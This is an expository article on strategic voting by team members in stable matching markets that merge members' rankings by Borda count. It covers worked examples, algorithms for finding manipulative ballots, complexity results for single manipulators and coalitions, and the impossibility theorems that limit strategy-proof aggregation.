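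When three or more partners are attainable, a member who knows which ones they are but not how teammates vote can get a worse match by misreporting. In the team choosing among E, F, G and H, the fourth member got their favorite, H, by submitting the ballot H, G, F, E. Suppose the three honest members had instead voted E, F, H, G once and F, E, H, G twice, which gives E 7 points, F 8 and H 3. H can no longer win. A truthful vote would tie E and F at 9 points, and the team would get E, the fourth member's second choice. The misreport leaves E at 7 and raises F to 9, so the team gets F, whom this member likes less.

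A member who knows neither the menu nor the votes has no safe lie. An honest ballot puts each partner one place above the next, which already uses the full distance from top to bottom, so a lie can widen the gap between some partners only by narrowing or reversing it between others. If those others turn out to be the only attainable ones and the vote is close, the lie backfires. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) proves the corresponding result for ordinary elections under the Borda rule, where a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no lie that is sometimes better than the truth and never worse.

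They also studied voters who know most, but not all, of the other ballots. Deciding whether such a safe lie exists is NP-hard even when as few as four pairwise comparisons are missing from each ballot, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This hardness carries over to matching because, when every partner ranks a team first, everyone is on that team's menu and its members face an ordinary Borda election.

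How hard the problem is depends on how much certainty the manipulator wants. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2016) compares three goals for a lone Borda manipulator who wants a particular candidate to win but knows only part of the other voters' rankings. If some ballot works however the missing comparisons turn out, it is easy to find. Deciding whether any ballot works in at least one case is hard, and so is deciding whether a single ballot works in every case where success is possible. A cautious manipulator can therefore compute the answer easily, but may learn that no ballot is certain to succeed.

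Conitzer and colleagues suggest that limiting what voters know about each other's ballots could be a promising way to prevent strategic voting. In small teams, computational difficulty adds little to this protection. Hardness results describe how the work grows as elections get larger, but T has only two voters besides r and four partners to rank. Even if r knew nothing about p's and q's ballots, r would have only 576 combinations to consider and 24 ballots to test against each. A computer can check all 13,824 possibilities almost instantly. Limited information can still stop r, though, because the best ballot may differ from one combination to the next.

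## What changes when the team receives proposals?

On the receiving side, even a single person who knows what they want can gain by misreporting. A rejected proposer moves on to someone else and may displace another proposer, who may displace a third, and the chain can end with a better offer to the receiver who started it. An honest receiver always keeps the better of two proposers, but sometimes such a chain starts only if the receiver rejects the better one.

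*Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) gives an example with two students and two schools, in which each student's favourite school prefers the other student. Both students apply to their favourites and get their first choices straight away, and both schools get their last. If one school refuses its only applicant, that student applies to the other school, which drops its own applicant, and the dropped student applies to the first school. Both schools now have their first choices. But the first school has to leave the student it refused off its list to do this. If it must rank both students, it can't gain by changing their order, because only one of them ever applies.

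A receiver truncates its list when it leaves off everyone below a certain point. David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor studied truncation in 1985 and, as Bailey recounts, proved that some receiver can gain by misreporting whenever a market has two or more stable matchings. Shen, Tang and Deng (2018), in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, add that if all receivers truncate their lists in the right place, each gets the best partner it could have in any stable matching. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, prove that if participants know each other's preferences and lie no more than they need to, every equilibrium gives the receivers their best stable matching. The proposing side then loses the advantage it has when everyone is honest.

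In the model of Schmerler and colleagues, teams can reorder their rankings but can't truncate them, because every ranking must be complete. Teo, Sethuraman and Tan (2001), in *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited*, worked out a receiver's best lie under this restriction. They found that reordering doesn't always get a receiver its best stable partner, and that receivers in their simulations could rarely gain by lying.

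Truncation is far more powerful. In a random market with a thousand participants on each side, an honest receiver gets about its 145th choice on average. *One Strategic Woman* (Kupfer, 2026) analyses a single receiver that may leave names off its list while everyone else is honest. If this receiver rejects everybody, about 145 different proposers come to it. By truncating its list, it can get its favourite among them, who is on average about its seventh choice. These numbers are rough because Kupfer's formulas are exact only in the limit of very large markets. The receiver can hold out because the run doesn't end until every receiver holds an offer. A receiver with a complete list holds an offer from the first proposal onwards, so the run ends once all the others hold one too, often before any chain of rejections has come back to it.

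### A lie that helps the whole team

Reordering can still work. Suppose three applicants, m1, m2 and m3, propose to three employers, w1, w2 and w3. (The letters come from the "men" and "women" of the usual version.) Employer w1 is a team with members p, q and r, whose rankings differ from those in team T. Everyone votes truthfully:

| Member of w1 | Ranking | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | m1, m2, m3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
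| q | m1, m3, m2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| r | m1, m3, m2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The sincere team list is m1, m3, m2. The other participants have these rankings:

| Applicant | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w2, w1, w3 | w2 | m3, m1, m2 |
| m2 | w1, w2, w3 | w3 | m1, m3, m2 |
| m3 | w1, w2, w3 | | |

Now let r report m1, m2, m3, swapping the last two. The totals become 6 for m1, 2 for m2 and 1 for m3, so the team list is m1, m2, m3. The two runs go as follows:

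| Round | r is honest | r swaps m2 and m3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m1 asks w2. m2 and m3 ask w1, which keeps m3 and rejects m2. | m1 asks w2. m2 and m3 ask w1, which keeps m2 and rejects m3. |
| 2 | m2 asks w2, which keeps m1. | m3 asks w2, which takes m3 and drops m1. |
| 3 | m2 asks w3, which has no other offer. The run ends. | m1 asks w1, which takes m1 and drops m2. |
| 4 | | m2 asks w2, which keeps m3. |
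| 5 | | m2 asks w3, which has no other offer. The run ends. |
| Result | w1 gets m3, w2 gets m1, w3 gets m2. | w1 gets m1, w2 gets m3, w3 gets m2. |

The lie matches w1 with the applicant all three members like best. Member p moves from third choice to first, and q and r move from second to first. This can't happen in a proposing team, where a lie that changes the match always makes at least one member worse off.

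The members agreed about m1 and m1 was attainable, which would have been enough for a proposing team to get m1 with honest votes. Here an honest list keeps m3 at w1, so m3 never proposes to w2 and displaces m1 there, and m1 never proposes to w1. The menu is therefore much less informative for a receiving team, because all three applicants are on w1's menu but the team doesn't automatically get the one it ranks highest.

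A team can gain from a misreport even when its members all agree. Suppose all three members rank the applicants m1, m3, m2. The honest totals are 6, 3 and 0, and w1 gets m3 again. If r makes the same swap as before, m3 still beats m2 by 2 points to 1, and w1 still gets m3. But if r puts its last choice first and reports m2, m1, m3, then m1 has 5 points and m2 and m3 have 2 each. The tie goes to m2, who comes first alphabetically, and the chain brings m1 to w1. This is the only one of r's six possible ballots that gets m1 for w1.

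Whether these lies work depends on the other participants' preferences. If w2 preferred m1 to m3, it would reject m3 in round 2. Then m3 would go to w3, and w1 would be left with m2, whom q and r like least. To avoid this risk, r must know how w2 will respond to m3. *It's Not All Black and White*, a 2025 paper on risk-avoiding participants, gives an example in which a receiver who knows the preferences of five others can reorder its list in a way that may help it and can't hurt it. If receivers can also truncate their lists, knowing the preferences of three others can be enough.

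### The second-best proposer

Vaish and Garg (2017), in *Manipulating Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, give an example with a longer chain, in a market with five participants on each side. One receiver ranks the proposers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, from best to worst. When it is honest, only 4 and 5 propose to it, and it gets 4. Suppose it rejects 4 and keeps 5 instead. Then 4 proposes elsewhere and displaces 3, who proposes to the receiver. Accepting 3 would already be a gain, but if the receiver rejects 3 as well and keeps 5, then 3 displaces 2, who also proposes to it. The receiver now accepts 2 and rejects 5. It can't do better, because rejecting 2 wouldn't lead 1 to propose.

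Proposer 5 acts as a placeholder. The receiver doesn't want 5, but it has to hold someone while it rejects 4 and 3, so its reported list must rank 5 above both. The list 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 does this by moving only 5, from last place to directly behind 2.

Vaish and Garg prove that a receiver can always achieve its best result from reordering by moving one proposer in this way. Their main tool is the swapping lemma, which covers what happens when a receiver swaps two neighbours on its list and changes nothing else. The result depends on who proposed to the receiver before the swap:

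- If at least one of the two neighbours never proposed, the receiver's match stays the same.
- If both proposed, but neither is among the receiver's two best proposers, the match also stays the same.
- If they are the second-best and third-best proposers, the receiver either keeps its partner or gets the third-best, who is worse.
- If they are the best and second-best proposers, one of them is the second-best proposer after the swap. At most one new proposer can therefore be better than the old partner.

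Only swapping the two best proposers can bring a better offer. For w1, these are m3 and m2, the only ones who propose when everyone is honest. After the swap, m1 also proposes, and m2 is second-best.

Schmerler and colleagues extend the lemma to whole lists by applying it repeatedly. The target is the partner a team gets, and the runner-up is the best proposer it rejects. The team can rearrange its list in any way that keeps the target above the runner-up and the runner-up above everyone else who proposed. The same people will propose, and the team will still get the target. Those who never proposed can go anywhere on the list, even at the top.

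Because the runner-up proposes as well as the target, the team can change the order of its weaker proposers without harm. If the team rejects all the weaker proposers, both the target and the runner-up will propose, and the team holds whichever offer comes first until the other arrives. Changing the order of the weaker ones could do harm only if the run ended early, with the team holding one of them. At that point every other receiver would have an offer. If the team then went on rejecting weaker proposers, the run would end as soon as either the target or the runner-up proposed, and the other never would. But rejecting the weaker proposers brings both offers, so the run can't end early.

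### How to find the ballot

A manipulator in a receiving team therefore has to get two proposers into the right places on the team list. The target must be ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up must be ahead of everyone else who proposes. These aims pull against each other, because every point for the runner-up makes it harder for the target to stay in front. The manipulator also doesn't know in advance who the runner-up should be, so the algorithm of Schmerler and colleagues tries everyone:

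1. Choose a possible runner-up from the proposers other than the target.
2. Put the runner-up first on the ballot and the target second. If the runner-up then beats the target on the team list, put the target first instead, and the runner-up in the highest place that leaves the target ahead. If no place does, return to step 1 and try someone else.
3. Run deferred acceptance, counting zero points from this ballot for everyone not yet on it. If the team doesn't get the target, or the runner-up doesn't propose, return to step 1.
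4. Put everyone who didn't propose in the highest free places.
5. Put the remaining proposers in the last places, with the one the other members' votes favour most at the very bottom.
6. Run deferred acceptance again with the finished ballot. If the team gets the target, the ballot works. If not, return to step 1. When no runner-up is left to try, no ballot works.

In w1, r's target is m1. With m2 as the runner-up, r ranks m2 first and m1 second. The votes of p and q give m1 four points and m2 and m3 one each, so m1 still beats m2 by 5 points to 3. In the trial run, w1 gets m1, and m2 proposes along the way. Only m3 remains to be ranked, so the ballot is m2, m1, m3. The lie in the worked example, m1, m2, m3, also succeeds, but the algorithm's ballot gives m2 one more point, which r needs in the team whose members all agree.

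When the team proposes, the algorithm always puts the target first, and it puts the strongest attainable rivals at the bottom. When the team receives proposals, the runner-up is often a rival the manipulator has to move up.

If a successful ballot exists, the algorithm finds one. In one of its attempts, the algorithm chooses the same runner-up as the successful ballot produces. Step 2 gives the runner-up as many points as possible without letting them overtake the target, which is at least as many as the successful ballot gives. Everyone else has zero points from the unfinished ballot, so none of the weaker proposers can overtake the runner-up. By the rule about whole lists, the same people propose as under the successful ballot, and the team gets the target. The people added in step 4 don't propose, so their points can't change this result.

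The weaker proposers must still be placed so that none of them passes the runner-up. Step 5 does this, by the counting argument for proposing teams with the runner-up in place of the target.

Schmerler and colleagues conclude that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of partners. Each possible runner-up requires at most two runs of deferred acceptance. With twenty partners there are nineteen possible runners-up, so r needs at most 38 runs per target, compared with 21 in a proposing team. The work for one target still grows roughly as k³. Finding a successful lie takes a little more computation on the receiving side, but the difference is negligible for a computer.

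### Tricking the market or tricking the team

In w1, r wouldn't need to hide the lie from p and q. All three want m1, so p and q would have good reason to agree to it. The lie works because of how m3 and w2 respond to a rejection.

A member of a receiving team can also gain by misreporting, as r did when team T proposed. Suppose T's partners now make the proposals. B and C both propose to T, which keeps C if the votes are honest, although r prefers B. r can use the algorithm to get B instead. The algorithm fails with A as the runner-up, because A never proposes to T. It works with C as the runner-up, because r can put B first and give C one point, and B wins the resulting tie. A and D fill the other two places, so the ballot is B, A, C, D. T now keeps B and rejects C, who goes to X, which is the same result the lie produced when T proposed.

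T received both proposals in the first round, and r's lie only changed which one it kept. T as a whole could not gain by lying, because a receiver that misreports can't get a better partner than its best stable one, and T's market has only one stable matching.

The manipulator has tricked the market for the team's benefit if the new partner is higher than the old one on the sincere team list, and has tricked the team if the new partner is lower. Strategy-proofness rules out the first kind of lie for a proposing team, while a receiving team is open to both. The change in the partner's sincere Borda total measures the combined effect on the members. In w1, the team moves from a partner with 2 points to one with 6, so its members gain four places between them. In T, the team moves from a partner with 6 points to one with 5, so its members lose one place between them.

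A lie that helps the team on balance can still hurt a member. Suppose that in the market of w1, p now ranks the applicants m3, m1, m2, while q ranks them m1, m2, m3 and r's ranking is unchanged. The honest totals are 5 for m1, 3 for m3 and 1 for m2, so the team list is m1, m3, m2 and w1 gets m3 as before. If r again swaps m2 and m3, those two tie at 2 points, m2 goes ahead, and w1 gets m1. Then q gains two places and r gains one, but p drops from first choice to second. Here r might say the lie served the team, and p could reasonably disagree. The algorithm works the same way in all these cases because it needs only a target, regardless of who benefits.

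The two kinds of lie also have different effects outside the team. According to a theorem that Shen, Tang and Deng use, if no lying receiver ends up worse off, then no other receiver does either, and no proposer gains. We can apply it to a team by treating its sincere list as its true preference. When w1 gets m1, w2 also moves from its second choice to its first, while m1 and m3 each fall from first choice to second. When r tricks T, the team is worse off by its sincere list, so the theorem does not apply. Another receiver, X, loses its first choice, and a proposer, B, gets its first choice.

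The two outcomes also differ in stability. Vaish and Garg prove that when a receiver gets the best partner it can by reordering its list, the resulting matching is stable under the true preferences. This holds for w1, so nobody outside the team has a reason to undo the result. But after r tricks T, T and C are a blocking pair under T's sincere list. If the lie came out, p and q would have a reason to reopen the match, and C would be willing.

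Lies of either kind may be hard to detect from outside. Vaish and Garg point out that a clearinghouse with only a rough idea of a receiver's preferences would probably not notice one proposer out of place. But a team member's ballot may have to change much more than the team list does. In the unanimous version of w1, only the last two names on the team list swap places, but r has to rank the least-liked applicant first. Teammates who see the ballots and know what r thinks would probably notice.

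Receivers in real markets can reorder their preferences without truncating them. *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (Shen, Deng and Tang, 2021) describes university admissions in China, where students propose and a national exam ranks them in the same order for every university. Some top universities also held their own exams and added points for students who did well, which let them move applicants up but not remove anyone. From 2010, several of these universities formed leagues, and many people suspected that the leagues were manipulating admissions together. The Ministry of Education urged them to dissolve in 2015. The suspicion doesn't prove that the leagues manipulated admissions, but the rules made it possible.

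A team member may be able to gain without casting a false ballot. Bailey studies participants who deliberately make themselves less attractive to some of the other side, which he calls tanking. Suppose r interviews m3 for w1 and makes the job sound so unpleasant that m3 comes to prefer w2. In the first round m3 proposes to w2 and displaces m1, who then proposes to w1. The team gets m1 although all three members voted honestly. Requiring members to vote truthfully, or checking their ballots afterwards, wouldn't prevent this.

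## Is manipulation harder for several members acting together?

Manipulators who coordinate their ballots have more power than one acting alone, but working out the best ballots is harder. Take a proposing team with four members and four possible partners, J, L, M and N, who all rank the team first. Every partner is on the menu, so the team gets whoever comes first on its list. Two members vote honestly:

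| Ballot | J | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, L, M, J | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| M, N, L, J | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The other two members both truly rank the partners J, N, M, L. If they vote truthfully, N gets 9 points, J and M get 6 each, and the team gets N. Neither can get J for the team by acting alone, because J can't get more than 6 points and N still has 7 if one of them ranks N last.

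Together, the two members can gain by misreporting. If one reports J, M, L, N and the other J, L, N, M, all four partners tie at 6 points, and the alphabetical rule puts J first. Each liar gains one place, while one teammate loses three places and the other loses two. The two false ballots have to be different, because if both members cast the same ballot with J first, the partner they ranked second would get 2 points from each of them and finish ahead of J.

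In a large election, a small coalition may be enough to change the Borda winner. Suppose some of the voters share one ranking and the rest vote at random. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) calculates how many must share the ranking before the voters who prefer its second candidate to its first can no longer make the second win by misreporting. With m candidates, the threshold is a share of (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is 40 per cent for four candidates and about 86 per cent for twenty. With twenty candidates and a share just below the threshold, the successful coalition contains only about 7 per cent of the voters.

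More manipulators still can't get a proposing team a partner who isn't on its menu, even if every member joins the coalition.

### Why two ballots are harder to find than one

Schmerler and colleagues prove that, on both sides of the market, it is NP-complete to decide whether a coalition can get its team a particular partner, even if the coalition has only two members. Their proofs adapt one from *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011), which settled the same question for ordinary Borda elections. It had been one of the last open questions of this kind about common voting rules.

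The proofs start from Permutation Sum, a number puzzle from scheduling research. Given q numbers that add up to q(q + 1), the task is to write the numbers from 1 to q in each of two rows, in any order, so that the columns add up to the given numbers. For 3, 4 and 5, the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work. The numbers 2, 2, 8 and 8 have no solution, because each 2 needs a 1 from both rows and each row has only one 1. Small puzzles are easy, but the general problem is NP-complete.

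Each puzzle can be turned into a vote in which two manipulators succeed exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For the puzzle 3, 4, 5, the vote has six partners, so each ballot gives them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The target wins ties. The honest votes put one strong rival 10 points ahead of the target, three others 7, 6 and 5 points ahead, and the sixth partner, the filler, behind the target.

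| Partner | Lead over target | Room | First false ballot | Second false ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Strong rival | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Rival 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Filler | below 0 | at least 10 | 4 | 4 |

"Room" is the number of points a partner can get from the two manipulators without passing the target. Both manipulators must put the target first and the strong rival last, or the strong rival stays ahead. Rivals 1, 2 and 3 have room for 12 points between them. The filler must get 4 points on each ballot, because otherwise these rivals get more than 12. That leaves each manipulator with 1, 2 and 3 points to give the three rivals, which adds up to exactly 12 over the two ballots. The manipulators must therefore assign these points so that the rivals' totals are exactly 3, 4 and 5, which is the original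 puzzle.

A fast method for finding the ballots would therefore also solve every Permutation Sum puzzle quickly. A single manipulator doesn't face this difficulty, because they fill in only one ballot and can put the strongest rivals at the bottom.

The difficulty in these proofs comes from the vote, and the matching plays almost no part. In the construction for a proposing team, every partner ranks the team first, so the vote is an ordinary Borda election. In the construction for a receiving team, every proposer ranks the team first, so they all propose to it in the first round and it keeps the one at the top of its list.

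### Writing the ballots one at a time

Schmerler and colleagues also give a fast method that nearly always works for a coalition in a proposing team. It fills in the ballots one at a time, following the algorithm for a single manipulator, which puts the target first and the strongest attainable rival last. It updates the totals after each ballot, so the order of the rivals can change from one ballot to the next.

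In the team choosing among J, L, M and N, the method's first ballot is J, L, M, N, which brings L, M and N level at 5 points, with J at 3. The second ballot raises J to 6 but must also give 2 points to one of the three rivals, who then has 7. The method fails because no second ballot can make J win after the best possible first ballot, although we have already seen two ballots that work.

A third manipulator would be enough. Suppose the second ballot was also J, L, M, N, so that L has 7 points, M and J have 6, and N has 5. The third manipulator then submits J, N, M, L, which brings J to 9 points and each rival to 7.

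One extra manipulator is always enough. If a coalition of some size can succeed, the method finds successful ballots for a coalition with one more member. The proof follows the strongest rival and any others who rank above it, or above another member of this group, at some stage. It has three steps:

1. The method always gives the group the lowest places on the ballot and the target the highest. No other ballots could make the group's average total lower or the target's total higher. If the smaller coalition can succeed at all, the group's average is therefore no higher than the target's total after that many ballots. In the example, both are 6 after two ballots.
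2. The group's totals are close together. If we list them in order, neighbours differ by at most one point, as 7, 6 and 5 do. Schmerler and colleagues call such a set 1-dense.
3. The extra ballot gives 0 points to the highest rival in the group, 1 to the next, and so on. Since there were no wide gaps, nobody finishes above the new total of the rival who was lowest. That rival was no higher than the average, and there are at most k − 1 rivals, so nobody in the group ends up more than k − 2 points above the target's old total. The target gains k − 1 points and finishes ahead.

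The totals stay close because a rival joins the group only by ranking above someone already in it, and the next ballot then gives more points to whichever of the two ranks lower, which helps that rival catch up.

The method can therefore fail only when the coalition has the smallest size that could succeed. But in a small team, it may be difficult to find one more member to join. The team in the example has only four members, and the two outside the coalition both rank J last.

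On the receiving side, the coalition also needs a runner-up who finishes behind the target but ahead of everyone else who proposes. As with a single manipulator, the method tries each possible runner-up in turn. If the runner-up's lead over the target from the honest votes is no larger than the number of manipulators, the manipulators put both in the top two places, some with the target first and others with the runner-up first. If the lead is larger, they all rank the target first and the runner-up lower, at about the same position on every ballot. The method then fills in the other partners one ballot at a time.

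Here Schmerler and colleagues can guarantee success only with two extra manipulators. The runner-up may have to be ranked among the weaker proposers, and the proposers directly above and below it then get points that differ by two. This can leave a gap of two between their totals, so the set is only "almost 1-dense".

The weaker proposers must also stay below the runner-up, whose total can't rise too far without passing the target. Two extra ballots raise the runner-up by at least 2k − 3 points, and the proof shows that no weaker proposer ends up more than 3k/2 − 2 points above the runner-up's old total. With twenty partners, these figures are 37 and 28, so the runner-up stays ahead. One extra ballot might often be enough, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

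### How much protection does the difficulty give?

An NP-complete problem has some hard cases, but they may be rare. Davies and colleagues tested three fast methods on tens of thousands of random Borda elections, with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 votes. In half the experiments, every ranking was equally likely. In the other half, voters tended to share rankings, and the second voter had a 50% chance of having the same ranking as the first.

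The oldest of the three methods constructs the ballots one at a time, as Schmerler and colleagues' method does. The other two first calculate how many points the coalition should give each candidate in total, then construct the ballots. This works because the points can always be rearranged into valid ballots without changing any candidate's total, as Davies and colleagues proved.

In the example with J, the two manipulators first give J both of their 3s, which leaves 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the other candidates. L has room for 3 points, M for 2 and N for 1. The Largest Fit method gives the largest remaining number to the candidate with the most room, so L gets 2 and 1, M gets 2 and 0, and N gets 1 and 0. These add up to the same totals as the two successful ballots. Average Fit also accounts for how many more numbers each candidate has to receive.

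The table shows how often each method succeeded with the smallest possible coalition:

| Method | Independent votes | Similar votes |
|---|---|---|
| One ballot at a time | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | 99.7% |

With four candidates, Average Fit was optimal in all 6,700 elections, and writing one ballot at a time was optimal in about 94 per cent of them. Davies and colleagues checked the results with an exact search, limited to one hour, which found the optimum in all but 178 of about 64,000 elections. A coalition in 2011 could therefore nearly always have computed an optimal manipulation.

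The experiments used ordinary elections, but proposing teams should be no harder to manipulate once the coalition knows the menu of partners the team can get. The coalition can then give any number of points to unattainable partners without harm, as with the filler in the puzzle. The experiments are weaker evidence about receiving teams, where the coalition also has to control which partner comes second.

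In small teams, a computer can try every combination of ballots. With six partners, 120 ballots put the target first, so two manipulators in a proposing team have only 14,400 combinations to check. The hard cases in the proof also come from very large teams. Davies and colleagues build the honest totals from pairs of ballots, and each pair moves one partner one point ahead of the others. The puzzle 3, 4, 5 needs 28 such pairs, or 56 honest members, and a puzzle with twenty partners needs 756 honest members. It may be possible to build hard cases with fewer voters, but NP-completeness gives a team of four students practically no protection. A coalition is more likely to fail because it doesn't know the menu or its teammates' votes, or because its members can't agree on a target.

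### Coalitions across several teams

So far, all the manipulators have belonged to one team and shared its match. Manipulators in different teams get different partners, and each may want something from the others' teams.

Dubins and Freedman showed that proposers who lie can't all get better partners. Mandal (2023), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, extends this to coalitions drawn from both sides, showing that if every member of a coalition gains by lying, they are all receivers.

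The theorem doesn't rule out that some liars gain while the others keep the partners they had. Huang's *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* gives an example with five proposers. Two of them get their third choices, and each one's first choice is the other's partner. They can't swap because two other proposers also propose to these partners while working down their lists, which prevents the swap. The other two can't keep either partner, so they lose nothing by moving the ones they would have proposed to to the bottom of their lists. If they do, the first two get their first choices, and the other two end up with the same partners as before.

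Huang proves that this is the only kind of lie that helps some proposers without hurting any of the liars. At least one accomplice gains nothing from any such scheme, so choosing at random among several schemes can't benefit everyone in the coalition. Proposers willing to risk a worse match can do better on average. In another of Huang's examples, three proposers all get their third choices, but any one of them can accept a fourth choice so that another gets a first choice. If they draw lots to decide who takes the fourth choice, the average rank of their matches improves from 3 to 8/3. Bailey finds a similar limit for participants who deliberately make themselves less attractive. A coalition on one side can't get every member a partner they prefer to their best stable partner, but it can sometimes do this for one member if another gains nothing.

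A proposer can also lie on behalf of a receiver. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, give an example with four participants on each side. Receiver w1 gets only one proposal, from m2, its last choice, so it can't gain by changing its own list. But m1, who would normally get its first choice, w3, can help by proposing to w1 first. The chain then runs as follows:

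1. w1 prefers m1 to m2 and rejects m2.
2. m2 proposes to w4 and displaces m3.
3. m3 proposes to w1, which prefers m3 and rejects m1.
4. m1 proposes to w3 and gets its first choice after all.

The lie gives w1 its second choice instead of its last and leaves m1 no worse off. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an accomplice never needs to do more than move one partner up its list, and that the best such move is easy to compute. In simulations with eight participants on each side, about 10 per cent of receivers could gain through an accomplice who was no worse off, while about 4 per cent could gain by changing their own lists. *Two for One & One for All* (2022) extends the idea to a proposer and a receiver who both lie, and to one proposer who lies for all the receivers.

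All these results measure gains and losses by the participants' own lists. They give little protection to teams whose members disagree, because a member can gain when the team is matched with a partner that its sincere list ranks lower. Two members of different proposing teams can both gain by misreporting together, even when neither could gain alone.

Suppose teams Y and Z have three members each, and there are four partners, A, B, C and D. In Y, two members rank them A, B, C, D, and the third, y, ranks them B, A, C, D. In Z, two members rank them B, A, C, D, and the third, z, ranks them A, B, C, D. Y's sincere list therefore starts with A, and Z's starts with B. A ranks Y first, and B ranks Z first. C and one other participant rank each other first, as do D and another participant.

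If everyone is honest, Y gets A, Z gets B, and the procedure ends after one round. Y's menu contains only A, and Z's contains only B, so no single member of either team can gain by misreporting.

Now let y report B, C, D, A. Y's totals become 7 for B, 6 for A, 4 for C and 1 for D, so Y asks B first. In the same way, z can make Z ask A first by reporting A, C, D, B. The results are:

| | z is honest | z lies |
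|---|---|---|
| y is honest | Y gets A, Z gets B | Y gets A, Z gets B |
| y lies | Y gets A, Z gets B | Y gets B, Z gets A |

If only y lies, B receives proposals from both teams and keeps Z. Y then proposes to A and gets the same partner as before. If both lie, the teams propose to different partners, and y and z each get their first choice. Their four teammates get their second choice instead of their first, and A and B each lose the team they like best.

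This doesn't contradict Dubins and Freedman's theorem, because Y and Z are both worse off by their sincere lists. But y and z would have no reason to care about that. They don't have to trust each other much either, because neither can lose by lying if the other is honest. Each team's menu had only one partner because the other team was expected to vote honestly. Once both manipulators lie, the partner each wants becomes attainable.

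Mandal's theorem likewise fails to protect team T. When r got T matched with B instead of C, B also gained, because B ranks T first and would otherwise have been matched with X. A member of a proposing team and a receiver can therefore conspire and both gain, which is impossible for two participants who are judged by their own lists. B could reward r for lying, but r has a reason to lie even without a reward.

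Disagreement inside teams also makes accomplices easier to find. In Huang's scheme, at least one accomplice lies without gaining anything. In a market of teams, the accomplice could be one member doing a favour for a friend in another team. If the accomplice's own team keeps the same partner, its other members lose nothing and may never notice. But the accomplice needs enough influence over the vote to change the team's list in the right place.

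Receivers have less trouble cooperating. Shen and colleagues prove that when several receivers manipulate together by reordering their lists, one result is best for all of them, so they have no reason to disagree about which false lists to submit. But if the receivers are teams, the result that is best according to every team's list may still be worse for some of the members who would have to cast the false ballots.

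Schmerler and colleagues suggest studying coalitions whose members belong to different teams, but nobody appears to have published an analysis since. The most closely related recent work, *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak, 2025), studies many pairs of proposers and receivers who manipulate at the same time without coordinating, and gives a fast method for finding an outcome that no pair can improve on. But each participant has a single ranking, so there are no votes to manipulate.

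We don't know how hard it is to find the best lies for a coalition spread over several teams. The NP-completeness proofs don't cover this case when each team has only one manipulator, because they require two in the same team. Each manipulator then has only one vote to work out, but the partners their team can get depend on what the other manipulators do. The lies were easy to find for y and z.

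## Would another way of combining the rankings protect the team?

No rule protects a team completely if every member is to have a say. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about methods that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, the method is a dictatorship, meaning one particular voter's favourite among those candidates always wins.

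A proposing team gets the partner on its menu that ranks highest on its list, so for any given menu, a rule for merging ballots chooses one winner. If the menu has three or more partners and any of them could win, either one member decides alone or some member will sometimes gain by lying.

The team can't avoid this by letting a different member dictate for each menu, because it submits one list without knowing which menu it has. Suppose p decided when all partners were attainable, and q decided when only A, B and C were. If p's favourite was A and q's was B, the list would have to put A first to follow p and B above A to follow q, which is impossible.

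A dictatorship keeps a proposing team honest, since the dictator has no reason to lie and the other members can't affect the result, but it also leaves the team no reason to vote.

The theorem doesn't apply to menus with only two partners. In a majority vote between B and C, a member who votes for the one they like less can only make that partner more likely to win.

### Rules that produce a whole ranking

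A team's rule produces a ranking rather than a single winner, but this usually doesn't prevent members from gaining by misreporting. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of candidates as possible. A reasonable rule should treat all voters alike and rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does. Lederer proves that no such rule is strategy-proof if there are five or more candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a number of voters divisible by four.

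The proof relies on a computer. With five candidates and two voters, there are 14,400 possible pairs of ballots, and the rule must choose one of 120 rankings for each. Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with almost 60 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that no rule meets them all. The solver found the same for four candidates and four voters.

These results extend to larger elections. A rule for six candidates would give us one for five, because all voters could rank the sixth candidate last. A rule for four voters would give us one for two, because we could count each ballot twice. Copying ballots never turns an even number of voters into an odd one, so the theorem doesn't cover odd numbers of voters.

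Lederer showed that rules meeting all the conditions do exist for four candidates and three or five voters. T has three members and four possible partners, so such a rule exists for T, but it wouldn't keep T's members honest. The rule treats the members alike, so none is a dictator, and any partner can come first, since all three members might rank that partner first. If T's menu had three or four partners, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would therefore apply, and some member could sometimes get a better match by lying. Lederer's voters care about the whole ranking, whereas members in the model of Schmerler and colleagues care only about whom they get.

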